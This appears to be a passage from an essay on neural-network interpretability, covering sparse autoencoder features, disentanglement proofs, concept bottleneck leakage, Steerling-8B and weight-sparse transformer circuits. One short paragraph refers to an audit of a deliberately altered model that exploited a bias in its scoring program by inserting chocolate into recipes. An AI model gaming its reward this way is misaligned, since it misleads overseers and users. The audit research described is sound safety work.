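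Grindrod therefore defends holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. In a language model these relations are distances, and features are points in the same network, with the same status as words. This requires the features to be countable. There is always another direction between any two, but Grindrod doubts that there is a meaning halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems".

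The case against basic parts of meaning is persuasive, but it counts less against microfeatures than it might seem to. The connectionists needed similar things to have similar patterns, which Grindrod's holism also requires. They never needed a fixed list of basic parts, as the coffee example shows. A defender of features could add that features apply by degrees. Older attempts to define words by their parts treated each part as either present or absent, which may be one reason so few succeeded.

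Context matters more than in Smolensky's coffee example, where only one microfeature, "brown liquid contacting porcelain", had context in its label. All hundred features for "the" have context in their labels, and a large autoencoder may have millions of features.

### Do the features explain what the model does?

Researchers have to test both a recovered feature's label and its effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) argues that most labels describe only the texts in which a feature is active, not what would change without it.

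They looked for the other half in the weights, by computing which words each feature makes more likely. In two models of Google's Gemma-2 family, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". This share depends on the threshold they chose, so it is not a count of meaningful features. But the effects were real, since switching off a feature of this kind changed the score of its main word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matching strength. Many of the remaining features may have functions that a list of words would not reveal, such as directing the model's attention to an earlier part of the text.

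Interventions like this provide better evidence that recovered features affect a model's behavior than researchers had for most microfeatures. Rumelhart and McClelland, for example, did not trace "comed" through their network's weights. But the famous interventions are less natural. Grindrod points out that amplifying a feature often means raising its activity to a level it would never normally reach, and that the model may then produce nonsense.

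Chalmers distinguishes concepts from propositions, and even a complete list of active features would not show which propositions a model represents. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", which is the binding problem again. For safety, an analyst would need to know both the proposition and the model's attitude to it, since a model that predicts a disaster is very different from one that has the disaster as a goal.

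Chalmers allows that some features might stand for whole propositions. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, is said to mean that a piece of code is unsafe. But no dictionary could have a feature for every proposition, so the model must combine features, and the autoencoder doesn't show how. Chalmers points to work by Feng and colleagues, who found that a model links "Greg" and "Italy" by giving them matching values in a separate set of directions. Their method could then recover the fact that Greg lives in Italy, but it worked only for kinds of facts the researchers had specified beforehand. Smolensky's role vectors served a similar purpose, but he chose them himself.

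In the audit of the altered Haiku model, the sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, which was accurate but did not help find the cause. The text descriptions, by contrast, could state that the chocolate was there because of a known bias in the scoring program. Text can express such a claim directly, but the claim may be false, and the network that writes it is as opaque as the one it describes.

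## Can readable structure be built in, and at what cost?

Researchers can constrain a network so that some of its parts are readable from the start, instead of interpreting an opaque network after training. Designers in the 1980s did this by choosing the microfeatures themselves. Most newer designs either let the network learn its own features and constrain only their form, or supply labels for a single layer.

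### Separating factors without labels

The most ambitious approach uses no labels at all. Suppose a collection of pictures shows an object that varies in size, hue and position. A *disentangled* representation has a separate unit for each factor, so that a change in size changes only one unit. In the 2010s researchers pursued this with variational autoencoders, which compress each picture **x** into a few numbers **z** and then rebuild it. The network draws these numbers at random from a distribution *q* that it computes from the picture. One well-known version, the β-VAE, maximises

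average of log *p*(**x** given **z**) − β × distance between *q* and *p*(**z**)

The first term rewards reconstructing the input accurately. The second penalises departures from a fixed distribution in which the numbers are independent. A β above 1 strengthens this penalty and limits how much information the numbers can carry. Designers hoped the network would then give each independent factor its own number.

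Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data cannot guarantee this. Any two or more independent factors can be mixed, in infinitely many ways, into new factors that are equally independent and have the same distribution. The proof constructs such a mixture:

1. Replace each factor's value with its rank, meaning the proportion of cases that have a lower value.
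2. Replace each rank with the value that has the same rank on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the results. Independent bell curves of equal width look the same from every direction, so the rotated values are independent bell curves too.
4. Reverse the second step and then the first.

The table shows the ranks before and after a rotation by 45 degrees.

| Size | Hue | Mixed factor 1 | Mixed factor 2 |
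|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.97 |

Making an object larger now changes both mixed factors. Since either pair can generate exactly the same pictures, a program given only the pictures can't determine which pair a person would name.

The proof still allows a method to work if its assumptions fit the data. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions. To see whether existing methods made useful assumptions, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks. They ran six methods at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds each, on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the factors separated. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came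 from the random seed.

Some runs separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those runs without labels. The settings that worked best on one set of images and one measure of separation matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time when applied to another set and measure. Better separation also did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed to learn a later task. The extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that what counts as disentangled sometimes depends on the measure.

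Hinton's family-tree network did separate nationality from generation, but it learned from questions with correct answers, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

### Passing decisions through named concepts

If labels are available, designers can require the separation. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts a set of named concepts and then uses only those to predict the answer. For example, it might identify a bird's species from the predicted concepts "red wings" and "hooked beak". Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the species. If the last step is a weighted sum, a person can see what each concept contributed, or correct a concept and see how the answer changes.

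Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that the expert labour needed to label concepts has limited the use of these models. Some designers now have a language model write the labels, which saves work but makes the labels less certain.

A more basic problem is leakage, in which the concept units carry information that their labels don't mention. Suppose two species both have red wings, so the correct value of "red wings" is 1 for each. The network might output 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for the other, and the last step could use this difference to distinguish them. The label would correctly predict when the unit is active but not everything it does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage by the condition

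*I*(predicted concept; answer) > *I*(true concept; answer)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage can also occur between concepts, when one concept's unit carries information about another.

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage still occurs. The network could, for example, wrongly report red wings for a species whenever this helps the last step. Some designers have instead given each concept a list of numbers to recover lost accuracy. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this tends to increase leakage.

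*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by giving each training picture the concept labels of another picture. The labels then contain no information about the picture, so a network that still identifies it must be using other information. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" model, which doesn't use hand-labelled concepts, leaked strongly.

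A model can also have a low leakage score even though its concepts do not explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. The score was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, and among the four designs it ranged from 0.002 to 0.108. But the design with the lowest score predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

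The networks of the 1980s mostly avoided this problem because their designers set the input values, so a unit for "human" could not carry extra information about the answer. In a concept bottleneck, the network computes the concept values, and training favors any extra information in them that reduces the error.

### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes several concept bottlenecks for text. In some, a language model proposes the concepts for a classification task. Sun and colleagues extended the approach to larger language models in 2025.

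A much larger example is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has a concept layer between the transformer's last layer and its output. As Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, the score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions:

score = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ (**k**ᵢ · **w**) + Σⱼ *u*ⱼ (**v**ⱼ · **w**) + **r** · **w**

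Here **w** is the token's list of output weights. The first sum covers the known concepts, which had labels during training, with activities *c* and directions **k**. The second covers the unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels, with activities *u* and directions **v**. The residual **r** is what the concepts leave out. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* reports 33,732 known concepts and 101,196 unknown ones, exactly three times as many.

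Guide Labs used software to label the training text because people could not have done it by hand. The software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into the list of known concepts. A trained annotator then labelled more than a trillion tokens.

The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and reports a small loss of performance that did not grow with scale. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison with and without the layer is the better measure of the layer's effect, because the open models also differ in training data and computation. Guide Labs ran both comparisons on its own design.

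The unknown concepts still need interpretation after training, like the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken text encoding. Information can also bypass the concepts through the residual, although Guide Labs finds that larger models rely on it less.

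A more serious limitation is that only the last step of the computation is readable by design, because the layers below the concept layer are an ordinary transformer. The sum can show how much the concept "law" contributed to the next word, but not how those layers determined that the text was about law.

### Holding most weights at zero

OpenAI researchers tried to make the computation itself easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. This discourages superposition because a unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units.

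After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights in use and usually reduces them to their final number by the halfway point. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The program also limits activity so that about a quarter of the units at each point are active.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each one, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when the researchers froze everything else at its average activation. At equal performance on the training text, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary, dense models.

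One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works as follows:

1. One unit in the first layer is active after either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information between tokens, uses the first unit to find the opening mark. It then copies the value of the second unit to the end of the string.
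3. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 weights. A node is a unit, an attention channel, or a point where the model reads from or writes to the residual stream. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them. Only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning on other text.

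A second circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Extra tokens lower the average, so the circuit should misclassify a long nested list as flat. In an invented example, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two among 40 give only 0.05. The full model and dense models of similar ability did make this mistake. An extra opening bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite error. Predicting new mistakes is much stronger evidence for the circuit's labels than fitting known examples.

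The researchers chose tasks that looked simple and interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each circuit. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work.

### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the circuits built for this. On the H100, a common AI chip, those circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

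Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its performance and its readability. But Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same limit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used a larger model, with about 416 million weights, but set at most 90% of them to zero. At that level, about 42 million weights remain nonzero, and their share of the total is a hundred times the share in OpenAI's sparsest models.

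One possible way to avoid this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, Gao and colleagues changed the activation of the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

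Some of this sparsity may already exist in ordinary networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units in a language model's feedforward layers describe its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. As with pruning, each unit still needs a label.

### Do the small circuits describe the model?

Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduced the main result on most of the tasks it tried, but found that the search for small circuits can produce misleading ones. In one test, the circuit had to predict "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, which makes no sense as English. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes.

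In another task, the last word of a sentence about two people should be "him" or "her" to match the first person. The search used only examples in which the two people were of opposite sex, so a circuit could succeed by using either name. The full model got 81% of same-sex examples right, so it could not have relied only on the second name. But many of the circuits did, and they failed on nearly all of the same-sex examples.

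Drori set the unused nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the search procedure than against sparse training. OpenAI's bracket circuit is better supported because it predicted errors in the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits and tested single weights from the feedforward layers. They removed a weight and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not:

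score = min(recovery where the rule applies, 1 − recovery where it does not)

By the strictest test, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. For a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. The gap remained among weights with similar effects on the models' predictions.

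This is more than anyone showed for the past-tense network, even though each of its weights connected two labeled units. Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model failed the test, and a rule that passes describes when a weight matters but not what it does.

### Recent networks with roles and fillers

Smolensky's group has continued to build networks around tensor products, which combine a filler with a role. In their NECSTransformer, each token has a set of role vectors, and the network binds information from other tokens to these vectors. The designers fix the number of roles, but training determines what each one means.

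Smolensky and colleagues tested this design on copying sequences of five digits. They left out of training every sequence in which a digit matched its position, such as a 4 in fourth place. They trained 100 networks of each type, and more than two thirds of the role-and-filler networks learned to copy every sequence perfectly, compared with about a third of ordinary transformers and none of the older recurrent networks. When the test did not require this kind of generalisation, the role-and-filler network needed about a tenth as many examples as the others.

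The learned roles are only partly readable. In a network that answers questions about Wikipedia articles, some roles correspond to grammatical properties such as "plural", and some fillers correspond to meanings of "who". The network sometimes assigned the question-word filler to the name of the television character Dr. Who. When it did, it was five times as likely to answer wrongly. Knowing what the filler meant therefore helped to diagnose the error, but the designers had to work out that meaning after training.

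In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues made a fully readable network by writing a program of condition-action rules and compiling it into the weights of a modified transformer, without training. Given one example of a passive sentence turned into a logical formula, the network can do the same with a new sentence, even if the symbols are meaningless. Every unit and connection has a known purpose because the researchers put it there, as Touretzky and Hinton did with their production system in 1985. The method can in principle express any computation, but someone has to write the program for it.

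### How far have readable designs scaled?

The table compares these designs with the microfeature networks of the 1980s.

| Design | Source of the meanings | What remains unlabelled | Largest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen microfeatures | the designers | the combined effect of the weights | about 2.6 million weights |
| Concept bottleneck for language | labels on the training text, written mostly by software | the layers below the concepts, and some of what passes through them | 8 billion weights |
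| Weight-sparse transformer | training, with labels added later | most of the nonzero weights | tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Compiled symbolic program | the programmers | nothing | small symbol-manipulation tasks |

Steerling-8B uses the method closest to that of the 1980s networks, because its designers supplied a list of meanings before training. But concepts such as "law" and "humor" are too broad to be microfeatures, as are many sparse autoencoder features. The unit for "any opening quotation mark" is narrower and so closer to a microfeature, but researchers named it only after training had produced it.

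Steerling-8B is the largest readable design, but its readability is also the shallowest, because its labels cover only the last step before the output. It still has less than a hundredth as many weights as a trillion-parameter model. In weight-sparse transformers, researchers can trace a computation from input to output, but so far only for simple tasks in small models.
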